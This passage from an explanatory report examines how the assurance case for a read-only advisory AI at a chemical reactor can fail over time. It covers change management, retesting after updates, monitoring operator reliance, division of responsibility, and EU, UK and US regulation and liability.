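Suppose, purely for illustration, that each month there is a 2% chance that something breaks one of those four premises without anyone noticing. After three years without testing, the chance that all four still hold is 0.98^36, or about 48%. If the owner-operator retests them every six months and repairs any break it finds, the chance of an undetected break never exceeds about 11%. The reactor's relief valve needs regular tests for the same reason.

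### Three ways a sound case becomes false

A deliberate change can have an effect that nobody notices. Suppose the owner-operator moves the AI's screen next to the control-room displays so that operators can read it without turning round. No new cable crosses the boundary, and everyone sees the move as a convenience. But when the 90 °C alarm sounds, operators now see the AI's summary first, and their response starts to depend on it.

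A temporary exception can become permanent. If the plant-side proxy fails, the site may let the supplier connect from outside to repair it. Closing the connection afterwards is a separate job, and nothing stops working if nobody does it.

Such an exception reportedly left a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia exposed to an attack in 2017. Intruders reached the plant's safety controllers with malicious software that became known as Triton. The controllers had a physical key switch, and the plant's design assumed that the switch would prevent changes to their programs in normal running. Staff had reportedly left it in programming mode, so it could not stop the intruders from changing the programs.

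A key switch protects a controller only while it is in the right position, so the reactor's owner-operator needs a record of its current position as evidence, not just a drawing that shows the switch. If the trip's logic solver reports the position of its switch, an alarm in the control room can sound whenever the switch leaves the run position without an approved job.

The third way is that operators gradually stop checking the advice. Nobody reviews this shift, because it involves no technical change and nobody proposes it. Adelard warns that an AI can become less reliable while its users still trust it because of its earlier performance. Suppose the AI's hazardous recommendations rise from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, and operators who used to accept half of them now accept three quarters. At 1,000 recommendations a year, the hazardous advice they accept rises from 0.5 to 1.5 cases a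 year.

### What the usual changes can break

| Change | Premise at risk | What could happen at the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Wrong advice is caught | The AI makes errors that operators have not learned to recognise |
| Retraining on recent data | Wrong advice is caught | After a year of following the AI, the plant has few recent records at the trusted settings of 10 tonnes an hour and 80 °C, so the AI advises poorly there |
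| Drift in plant data | Wrong advice is caught | A sensor slowly loses accuracy, and both the AI and the operator rely on it |
| New data connector | Nothing flows back, or collecting data does no harm | The connector needs replies, so the installer adds a return path, or it requests readings directly from a controller |
| Vendor remote support | Nothing flows back | The support link enters on the plant side of the diode |
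| Accept button added to the AI's screen | Nothing flows back, and wrong advice is caught | The button writes to the control system, and operators click faster than they used to type |
| Cut in control-room staff | Safety does not rest on the AI, and wrong advice is caught | The remaining operator relies on the AI to watch the trends and has no time to check its advice |

Sensor drift can defeat two safeguards at once. In the earlier example, the jacket could handle 12 tonnes of feed an hour when the reactor was 60 degrees hotter than the cooling water, or 0.2 tonnes for each degree of difference. Suppose the water is at 28 °C but its sensor has drifted and reads 25. With the reactor at 80 °C, the AI calculates that 11 tonnes an hour is safe, when the true limit is 10.4. If the control system calculates its own limit from the same sensor, it lets the recommendation through. Regularly comparing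 the sensor with a second one would reveal the error.

The AI's performance can also decline even when every sensor is accurate. CISA notes that changes to a production process can make a model less accurate. According to Adelard, an AI tends to perform best in the conditions most common in its training data. If the training records come mostly from operation at 10 tonnes an hour and the plant then runs at 9 for months, the advice may get worse even though every reading is within the range of the training data.

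### Why a small update can invalidate earlier tests

When engineers correct an error in conventional software, they can usually work out which functions the correction affects and retest only those. Adelard explains that this fails for machine learning because retraining can change the model's behaviour on every input, including those it used to handle correctly. Even the order of the training data can significantly affect the result.

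Suppose the AI recommends too much feed on hot days. The supplier retrains it and finds no errors in 200 hot-day tests of the new version. But the retraining might also make the AI recommend 12 tonnes an hour at 78 °C on cold mornings, the combination that leaves too much unreacted feed in the vessel. Neither the hot-day tests nor the old version's good record on cold mornings can reveal this.

The owner-operator therefore has to repeat all the tests. To be 95% confident that the new version gives hazardous advice less than once in 1,000 times, the owner-operator needs about 3,000 realistic cases without a hazardous answer. A program can compare the predictive model's two numbers with the plant's limits, but a person has to read the language model's answers, which takes 100 hours at two minutes each.

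If the case relies on operators to reject 99 of every 100 hazardous recommendations, the owner-operator also has to repeat the trial with 299 seeded errors for each AI update. With monthly updates, each of 20 operators would face about 180 seeded errors a year. Limits in the control system avoid much of this work because they apply to every version of the AI.

CISA recommends updating models regularly with new plant data to keep them accurate. But each update makes earlier test results out of date, so the owner-operator has to choose between retesting repeatedly and letting the model gradually become less accurate as the plant changes. For the reactor, two planned updates a year would be a reasonable start, with the old version kept ready in case the new one fails its tests. Adelard advises plants to consider this burden during the AI's development, because the upkeep may be feasible only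 for systems that will change very little.

An AI that keeps learning in operation has no fixed version to test. Adelard would limit this kind of AI to uses where the plant can tolerate anything it might do in future. That rules out the language model at the reactor.

The owner-operator may not know the model has changed. According to Adelard, most uses of language models adapt a general-purpose model that another company built. If that company hosts the model, it can replace it overnight with no visible change on the reactor's screen. The contract should therefore fix the version and require notice before any change. CISA also advises requiring vendors to disclose signs that their AI can give improper advice, and letting the operator control which AI features are on.

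### Whether existing reviews would catch an AI update

Hazardous plants already have procedures for reviewing changes, but engineers wrote them with pipes, valves and controllers in mind, so an update to a read-only tool outside the control network can easily go unreviewed.

#### The US process safety rule

*Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (29 CFR 1910.119, eCFR) is a rule meant to prevent or limit catastrophic releases of dangerous chemicals. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, enforces it.

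*Management of Change* (2004), from a US Department of Energy handbook, quotes the requirement that employers have written procedures for managing changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and to facilities that affect a covered process. Before a change, employers must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions and how long it will last. The duration matters most for temporary exceptions. The supplier's Friday-night connection, for example, should close automatically on a set date.

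The rule exempts "replacements in kind", which it defines as those that satisfy the design specification. A new version of the AI may not qualify, even if it has the same screen and the same job as the old one. Adelard argues that training data in effect serves as an AI's specification, so a model retrained on different data has a different specification.

It is less clear that an AI on the business network counts as process technology or equipment. A change to the operating procedures is the surest trigger for a review, for example if the new version of the AI comes with an instruction to consult it before changing the feed. An update that doesn't change the written procedures could well go unreviewed.

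A staffing cut may also require a review. *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*, a note by the law firm Fisher Phillips, explains that an organisational change requires a review if it affects one of the elements the rule lists. For example, a large cut in a maintenance budget could do so by changing how often the plant tests its equipment. Removing an operator from the reactor's night shift should therefore trigger a review if the alarm procedure is written for two people.

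#### Modification under IEC 61511

*Safety Instrumented Systems*, a textbook, treats changes to processes, control systems, safety systems and procedures as inevitable. But IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety systems, requires a plant to analyse the effect on safety only before it modifies the safety system. An AI update would not start this review because it alters no sensor, logic or valve in the reactor's trip.

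Under the standard, plants should compare how often a safety function acts with the rate they assumed when they designed it. If a new version of the AI leads operators to cause more trips, this comparison should eventually reveal the increase, but only after the trips have happened.

#### Screening under 10 CFR 50.59

US nuclear plants use 10 CFR 50.59 to decide whether they need the NRC's approval before making a change. Staff first check whether the proposal counts as a "change". eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* defines the term as a modification to the plant or its procedures that affects a design function, how the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. If the proposal meets this definition, the plant must assess it against eight criteria. One is whether it would more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident already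 evaluated in the plant's safety report.

An update to a read-only tool formally affects no design function, so most updates would probably get no review beyond screening. But the rule also covers procedures described in the safety report, including "assumed operator actions and response times". Suppose the report assumes that an operator will isolate a leak within ten minutes, and the new version's longer explanations take three of those minutes to read. The update may then affect that assumption, which is a good reason to review it. The review will happen only if the person screening the update asks how operators use the tool.

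The NRC has proposed changing this rule in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which would let plants use quantitative risk results to show that an increase is no more than minimal. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC published the proposal on 1 July 2026 and that its chairman hoped the Commission would review a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027. For an advisory AI, the calculation would depend on how often operators accept hazardous advice, and a plant that has never measured this has no sound figure to use.

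#### A broader trigger for the reactor

The reactor's owner-operator should not wait for a legal definition to require a review. Its own management of change procedure can cover every change to the AI's version, training data, connections, screen and users. A short form could ask four questions, one for each premise that has to stay true:

- Does the change add or alter any connection?
- Does it take more data from the plant, or take it more often?
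- Will anyone do less, or watch less closely, because of the AI?
- Will operators receive different advice, or see it in a different way?

A single "yes" or "don't know" on the form would start a full review. If the supplier sends updates every week, staff will soon fill in the form without thinking. This is another reason to combine updates into two planned releases a year.

### Warning signs between reviews

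Forms will not catch operators who gradually stop checking the AI's advice, so the owner-operator also needs measurements from daily operation. In CISA's example of a read-only maintenance tool, the plant looks for outliers in the AI's predictions and keeps timestamped logs of its inputs and outputs. This monitors the AI, but not what people do with its advice. The signs and thresholds below are proposals for the example reactor, not taken from any standard or published guidance.

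| Sign | Normal value | Warning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked inbound connections, as logged by the business-side proxy | None, apart from one deliberate test a week | Any other attempt, or a test that is missing from the log | Disconnect the AI's server, trace the cause and repeat the connection survey |
| Share of advice accepted | 90% | Two or fewer refusals in a month | Run a short seeded-error trial |
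| Time taken to accept | About five minutes | More than one acceptance in ten takes less than a minute | Observe a shift to see what operators check, and reduce the number of recommendations |
| Drill without the AI: time from the 90 °C alarm to cutting the feed | Five minutes | Any crew takes more than six minutes | Give that crew extra practice and repeat the drill within a month |
| The same drill | Five minutes | Any crew takes more than seven minutes | Switch off the recommendations, and give the alarm no safety credit until every crew passes |

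The weekly test connection is there because an empty log could mean either that nobody tried to connect or that the logging has failed.

The threshold for refusals is based on the reactor's 1,000 recommendations a year, or about 83 a month. If operators normally refuse 10%, they should refuse about eight a month. They would refuse two or fewer by chance in fewer than one month in 100, so false warnings should be rare. After a warning, the seeded-error trial can show whether operators are checking less or the AI has improved. A sharp rise in refusals also deserves attention because it may be the first sign of drift.

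The owner-operator can measure acceptance without opening a path into the plant. The AI's server records when it displayed each recommendation, and the business network's copy of the historian shows when the setpoint changed. At the reactor, the monitoring results belong on a separate screen, because showing them on the existing control-room displays, which CISA suggests as the ideal, would breach the boundary.

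Operators who know someone is timing them can wait before typing in the number. The owner-operator should therefore use these figures to decide when to investigate, not to rank individuals.

Switching off the recommendations should be an easy decision, because it costs only money. If managers hesitate because they doubt that the crew can run the reactor safely without the AI, the third premise has already failed.

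## Who has to defend the boundary

Somebody at the reactor needs the authority to switch off the AI's recommendations, and somebody has to run the drill that shows when to do so. A manager might call both people "responsible", and use the same word for the reviewer who should have spotted a flaw and the company that pays damages. An owner-operator has to keep four responsibilities apart:

- **Owning the risk:** deciding whether the plant may run with the AI, and stopping it when the assurance case no longer holds.
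- **Producing the evidence:** supplying the tests, drawings and records behind each premise.
- **Challenging the argument:** looking for reasons why the case might be wrong.
- **Answering for an accident:** facing the regulator, the courts and the injured.

Someone who did not produce the evidence should challenge it, because few people search hard for faults in their own work. The party that owns the risk should also answer for an accident, so that one party cannot profit from the AI while another takes the blame.

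The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI divides responsibility in a similar way. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), these developers must assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code does not cover plants, but the point about resources still applies, because a safety engineer cannot defend a premise if the supplier will not share its test results.

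### Why a supplier cannot take over the risk

The reactor's AI supplier probably knows more about machine learning than the owner-operator does, but it may not know enough about the plant to vouch for the AI's safety there. Whether a recommendation of 12 tonnes an hour is dangerous depends on the vessel, the cooling water and the number of operators on shift. The supplier may sell the same software to fifty plants without knowing that this reactor can withstand the heat from only 1.3 tonnes of unreacted feed.

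The guidance from CISA and its partners states that "humans are responsible for functional safety" but does not specify which humans. It adds that people make the oversight tools, which suggests that "humans" includes designers and managers as well as the operator on shift. It also tells owner-operators to agree on roles with the AI's manufacturer, the control-system supplier and any integrator, much as companies share responsibilities with a cloud provider. Such an agreement divides the work among those who sign it but does not bind the plant's neighbours, who are not parties to it.

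In Britain, the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 require a company that runs a site holding large quantities of dangerous substances (the "operator") to take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents and to demonstrate to the regulator that it has done so. Many duties under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 extend to whatever is "reasonably practicable", and section 40 makes the accused prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Once a prosecutor has shown that the plant put people at risk, an owner-operator whose defence relies on the AI being read-only has to provide evidence that it was.

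Nuclear licensees can pass on even less of the risk. They cannot transfer their site licence, and its conditions require them to have their own arrangements for producing safety cases and controlling modifications. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects licensees to be "intelligent customers", which means employing people who can judge what a supplier delivers. Licensees are also liable for nuclear damage without proof of fault, and the people harmed generally cannot sue a supplier instead.

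A contract can shift some of the cost of an accident from the owner-operator to a supplier. Suppose the reactor's supplier limits its liability to its annual fee of £200,000, and an accident costs £40 million. The supplier would pay 0.5% of the cost, and the regulator could still prosecute the owner-operator.

### Who supplies the evidence

IEC 62443, the international series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, distinguishes the asset owner, the product supplier and the service providers who integrate and maintain the system. It has separate parts for the owner's security programme, the service providers' work and the supplier's development process. A company can hold more than one role. The reactor's AI supplier is a product supplier when it sells the software and a maintenance provider when it updates the software remotely. As a maintenance provider it may hold passwords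 to equipment on the site, so it can make the first premise false without changing its product.

The series covers security, so it assigns nobody to handle authentic advice that is wrong, or an operator who has stopped watching the temperature. The owner-operator has to add those roles from process safety and operations.

| Premise | Who leads | What they hand over | What they need from others |
|---|---|---|---|
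| Nothing can flow back | OT security staff | Results of the inward-traffic tests and the connection survey | From the integrator, a drawing of what it actually installed, including temporary links and accounts |
| Collecting data does no harm | Control engineers | Controller and network load at peak collection | From the integrator, a list of every value collected and how often |
| Safety does not rest on the AI | Safety engineers | An analysis that gives the AI no safety credit and counts the demands from bad advice | From operations managers, real staffing levels and drill results |
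| Wrong advice is caught | Operations managers | Results of the seeded-error trials | From the supplier, known failure modes; from control engineers, tests of the limits on settings |
| All of this stays true | The manager in charge of management of change | Records of reviews and repeated tests | From the supplier, notice of every change before installation |

Control-room operators do not take the lead in defending any of the premises. The fourth premise is partly a claim about them, so they would be assessing themselves if they certified it. But they can provide information that nobody else can, such as which recommendations they refused, why, and when they felt too rushed to check.

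One person, such as the site manager, also has to sign the whole case, because a measure that supports one premise can weaken another. For example, security staff might set the plant-side proxy to fetch an hour of missed readings after every restart. This would keep the AI's data complete, but it would also send the controllers a burst of requests that the control engineers never measured.

For governing AI, CISA recommends involving senior leaders, experts in OT, IT and AI, cybersecurity teams and, where needed, AI vendors. The list does not mention process safety engineers, so an owner-operator that copied it could involve no one who knows what the credit for the 90 °C alarm depends on.

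### What the supplier has to disclose

The owner-operator has the most power to demand information from the vendor before buying the AI. CISA advises it to require explicit details of the AI's features, a list of the software's components, and where the vendor hosts its models. The owner-operator should also ask whether the product can work on site without a continuous internet connection. CISA warns that a secretive vendor can leave the operator unaware of functions that connect to the outside or alter standard engineering workflows.

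For the reactor, the contract could require the supplier to disclose:

- the exact version of the software and of any language model inside it, with 30 days' notice before either changes
- what has changed, including training data, built-in instructions, screens and functions
- test results for the new version, including the cases where it does worse than the old one
- every connection the software can open, in which direction and to whom, even if the feature is switched off
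- hazardous advice at any other customer's plant, within two days of learning of it

The last of these gives the owner-operator evidence it cannot collect alone. If the reactor receives about one hazardous recommendation a year, fifty similar plants receive about one a week between them, and only the supplier can notice a pattern.

Suppliers can fairly object to publishing training data or test methods that competitors could copy. An independent reviewer can inspect this material under a confidentiality agreement and report the result. If the supplier also refuses that, the owner-operator has to treat the AI's failure modes as unknown and rely on limits in the control system.

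### Why somebody has to attack the case

People who write a safety case usually work for an organisation that wants it to conclude that the system is safe. The best-known example of the danger is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in flight, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an independent inquiry, concluded that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a hot air duct.

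BAE Systems had drawn up the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence in the preceding years. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown for some 30 years, and treated the case as paperwork. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, but gave the ministry the impression that the work was complete. The unresolved hazards included the fire hazard from the duct. QinetiQ, which the ministry had engaged as independent adviser, supported the sign-off without having read BAE's reports properly.

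An owner-operator can make the same mistake by assuming its AI is "read-only anyway". It might then cite a successful diode test in its assurance case as proof that no other connection exists.

Supporters of assurance cases reply that named defeaters and independent assessment reduce this risk. Authors who have to write down specific reasons for doubt must at least look for some, and an outsider has less to lose by finding one. The Nimrod shows the limits of both remedies, since BAE's list included the fatal hazard and the ministry had an independent adviser. A list of defeaters helps only if approval has to wait until each one is resolved, and an independent assessor has to read the evidence to be of use.

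IEC 61511 requires a functional safety assessment team to include at least one senior, competent person from outside the project's design team. This requirement applies to the reactor's trip, but the owner-operator can use the same rule for the AI. A suitable challenger might be an engineer from another of the company's sites who does not report to the AI project's manager. They need permission to visit at night, access to the supplier's test results and the power to withhold approval.

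The challenger should write their own list of defeaters before reading the project team's list. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of how many both have missed. Suppose the team found 12 defeaters, the challenger found 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The challenger found half of the team's defeaters, so their 10 may be about half of all defeaters, which suggests a total of 20. The two lists contain 16 different defeaters, leaving about four that nobody has found. This estimate assumes that every defeater is equally easy to spot, but both parties find the obvious ones, so the true number is probably higher.

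### When EU law treats an AI as high-risk

The EU AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. The provider, generally the company that develops the system, must manage its risks, document it, declare that it conforms to the Act and register it. The deployer, generally the organisation that uses the system, has duties governing that use, such as assigning competent people to oversee the system (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?*, 2026).

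An AI system in critical infrastructure is high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in running digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of draft guidelines from the European Commission, adds that the organisation using the AI must be one that a government has designated a "critical entity". Chemical production is not on the list, so the reactor's AI falls outside this category, but the same software could fall within it at a heating plant run by a designated organisation.

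*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the legal meaning of "safety component" in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or if its failure or malfunction endangers people or property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance or performance optimisation does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

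The exemption for performance optimisation may not cover an AI even if it seeks more product for less energy. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that under the draft guidelines, an AI that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance counts as a safety component, whatever its provider says about efficiency, because its failure could cause an explosion or produce carbon monoxide. Unlike the reactor's AI, which acts only through an operator, that AI is part of the appliance.

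The Commission has not made clear how much this difference matters. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), the draft says that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. Yet some examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* seem to depend on it. An AI that warns a grid's control centre of a coming outage is not high-risk, partly because it only gives the operator more options. An AI that detects anomalies for an operator to check is not high-risk either. But one that detects anomalies to support decisions on critical functions such as shutdown is high-risk, although a person makes those decisions too.

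An owner-operator in a listed sector should therefore not treat the word "advisory" as an exemption. Independent safeguards give it a better argument. The Commission excludes a maintenance tool for gas pipelines because the tool does not directly control safety functions and the existing safety systems still work independently. The owner-operator can support the same argument with the evidence for its third premise.

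Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) explains that a system's intended purpose includes what the provider says in instructions, technical documents and sales material. So a supplier that advertises its optimiser as a way to "prevent runaway reactions" has described a safety function.

AI can also be high-risk as a safety component of a product, if EU law requires a third party to assess that product. Pressure equipment is covered, so an AI that a manufacturer sells as part of a pressure vessel's protection might qualify. The reactor's AI probably would not, because it was bought separately and sits on the business network. For machinery, the Omnibus leaves most of the detailed requirements to machinery law.

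The high-risk duties apply to the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, from 2 December 2027 and to products from 2 August 2028. A system already in use by then generally comes under them only if its design later changes significantly, for example through an update. The European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* on 19 May 2026 and, as Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* notes, extended the consultation to 23 July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

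### When a user becomes the provider

Under Article 25 of the Act, a user becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose the reactor's owner-operator also runs a designated heating plant and buys a general-purpose language model to write shift reports there. If the company later uses the model to decide when a boiler must shut down, it will probably have to meet the provider's duties.

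Under the Omnibus, the original supplier must then hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. These duties don't apply if the supplier has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A single sentence in the terms of sale could therefore leave the owner-operator with a provider's duties and none of the supplier's documents. Whoever approves a new use for the AI should read those terms first.

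### Who pays for damage

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even without proof of negligence, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. If a defect in the reactor's AI led to an explosion that injured a maintenance fitter, the fitter could claim against the supplier, and no contract between the supplier and the owner-operator could prevent the claim. The supplier would also be liable for defects that its updates introduced. An integrator that substantially modified the software outside the supplier's control could become liable as a manufacturer.

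A claimant still has to show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but courts can presume the defect or the link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, so the owner-operator's logs and test results could end up in court.

The directive compensates individuals and excludes property used only for professional purposes, so the owner-operator would have to rely on its contract to recover the cost of a damaged reactor. How the directive applies to advisory AI is unsettled. It covers software but not information as such, and a supplier might argue that the harm came from information an operator chose to follow. A claimant would answer that the software was defective because it produced dangerous settings.

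### What British and American regulators have issued

Regulators in both countries have mostly published guidance and research on AI in plants, so the general duties still apply. HSE says existing health and safety law covers AI, and it expects a risk assessment wherever AI affects health and safety at work.

ONR has gone into more detail. In 2020, Adelard reviewed the UK's nuclear regulation for ONR, looking for principles that AI might disrupt. In 2023, ONR and an industry research body funded a trial in a "regulatory sandbox", for which Adelard wrote example safety, security and environmental cases. ONR published its AI strategy in April 2024, and in September it published a joint paper with the Canadian and US regulators on AI in nuclear applications. The NRC also has a strategic plan for AI.

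For other American plants, the most relevant document is CISA's voluntary guidance, which acknowledges that international technical standards for AI mostly concern business IT. The US process safety rule covers hazardous chemicals whether or not a plant uses AI, but does not mention AI. Neither country has an official checklist for a read-only AI, so an owner-operator has to write its own argument and expect a regulator to test it.

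### One click and a trip

Suppose the supplier of the reactor's AI releases an update with a one-click "accept" button. The installation guide requires a link from the button to the control system, so the integrator adds one that bypasses the diode. The site approves the update as a change to a screen.

A month later, on a hot afternoon with the cooling water at 30 °C, the AI recommends 12 tonnes of feed an hour at 78 °C. At that temperature the jacket can remove the heat from only about 9.6 tonnes an hour. The operator clicks "accept". The control system's limit would have blocked the same numbers if the operator had typed them, but it does not check values that arrive over the new link. Unreacted feed has built up at the low setpoint, and it reacts faster as the reactor warms. The 90 °C alarm sounds, and the operator waits for the new settings to take effect. At 100 °C the trip closes the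 feed valve.

Nobody is hurt, because the cooling is still running. If it had failed as well, the reactor could not have withstood the 1.4 tonnes of unreacted feed.

| What went wrong | Who had to prevent it | What an investigator should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The update contained a function that writes to the plant | The supplier | The notice of the change, and whether it mentioned the function |
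| A new link went around the diode | The integrator | The updated network drawing and the approval for the link |
| The site reviewed only the screen | The manager in charge of management of change | The completed change form |
| Nobody found the link for a month | OT security staff | The date and result of the last connection survey |
| The limit ignored values from the link | Control engineers | Tests of the limit on every route into the controller |
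| The operator accepted hazardous advice | Operations managers | The results of a seeded-error trial with the button |

The owner-operator was responsible for this risk throughout. It was running an AI that could write to the plant under an assurance case written for one that could not. It would have to answer to the regulator even if the supplier had hidden the function, though it could then claim costs from the supplier for breach of contract. If the supplier's notice plainly described the button and its link, the site's review was the larger failure.

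If the form never reached the challenger, the procedure was at fault, but if the challenger saw the words "link to the control system" and approved the update anyway, they failed in the same way as the Nimrod's independent adviser.

### Whether the operator should take the blame

After an accident, the supplier and the managers could all point out that the operator clicked the button. People often defend advisory AI by saying that the human decides, and the same argument can easily be used to blame the operator. Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), describes how blame can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. The nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

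One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, but the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed it was shut and cut back the emergency cooling. The presidential commission that investigated called the operators' actions the major factor in making the incident serious, but it also blamed their training, procedures and control room design.

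The defence has some merit. If responsibility is spread over six departments and two suppliers, each can blame the others. A plant also needs someone who can stop the reactor without asking permission. Operators have choices too, and one who silenced the 90 °C alarm and left the room would deserve blame whatever the AI had recommended. British law requires employees to take reasonable care of themselves and others.

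Investigators can separate such cases by asking whether another competent operator would probably have done the same in that position. If half of the plant's operators accept this kind of advice in a seeded-error trial, the operator on shift acted as half of their colleagues would have, and disciplining that person does not change the acceptance rate. If only one operator in 50 accepts it, the individual's conduct deserves a closer look, though fatigue or a second alarm might still explain it.

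At the reactor, EU law's definition of a deployer also points to the company rather than the operator. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) quotes Commission guidelines on AI transparency that describe the deployer as whoever assumes responsibility for the decision to deploy a system and for how it is used. Assuming that responsibility "does not necessarily require technical control".

The plant's records can also shift blame onto the operator. If the button writes to the controller through the operator's account, the log will show that the operator entered 12 tonnes an hour, as if they had typed it. CISA recommends logging the AI under an identity distinct from users and other machines. The log should also record what the screen showed, how long the operator had to decide, and which other alarms were sounding. With those records, an investigator can judge whether the operator had a real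 chance to refuse. The owner-operator has to show, before any accident, that the operator would have that chance.
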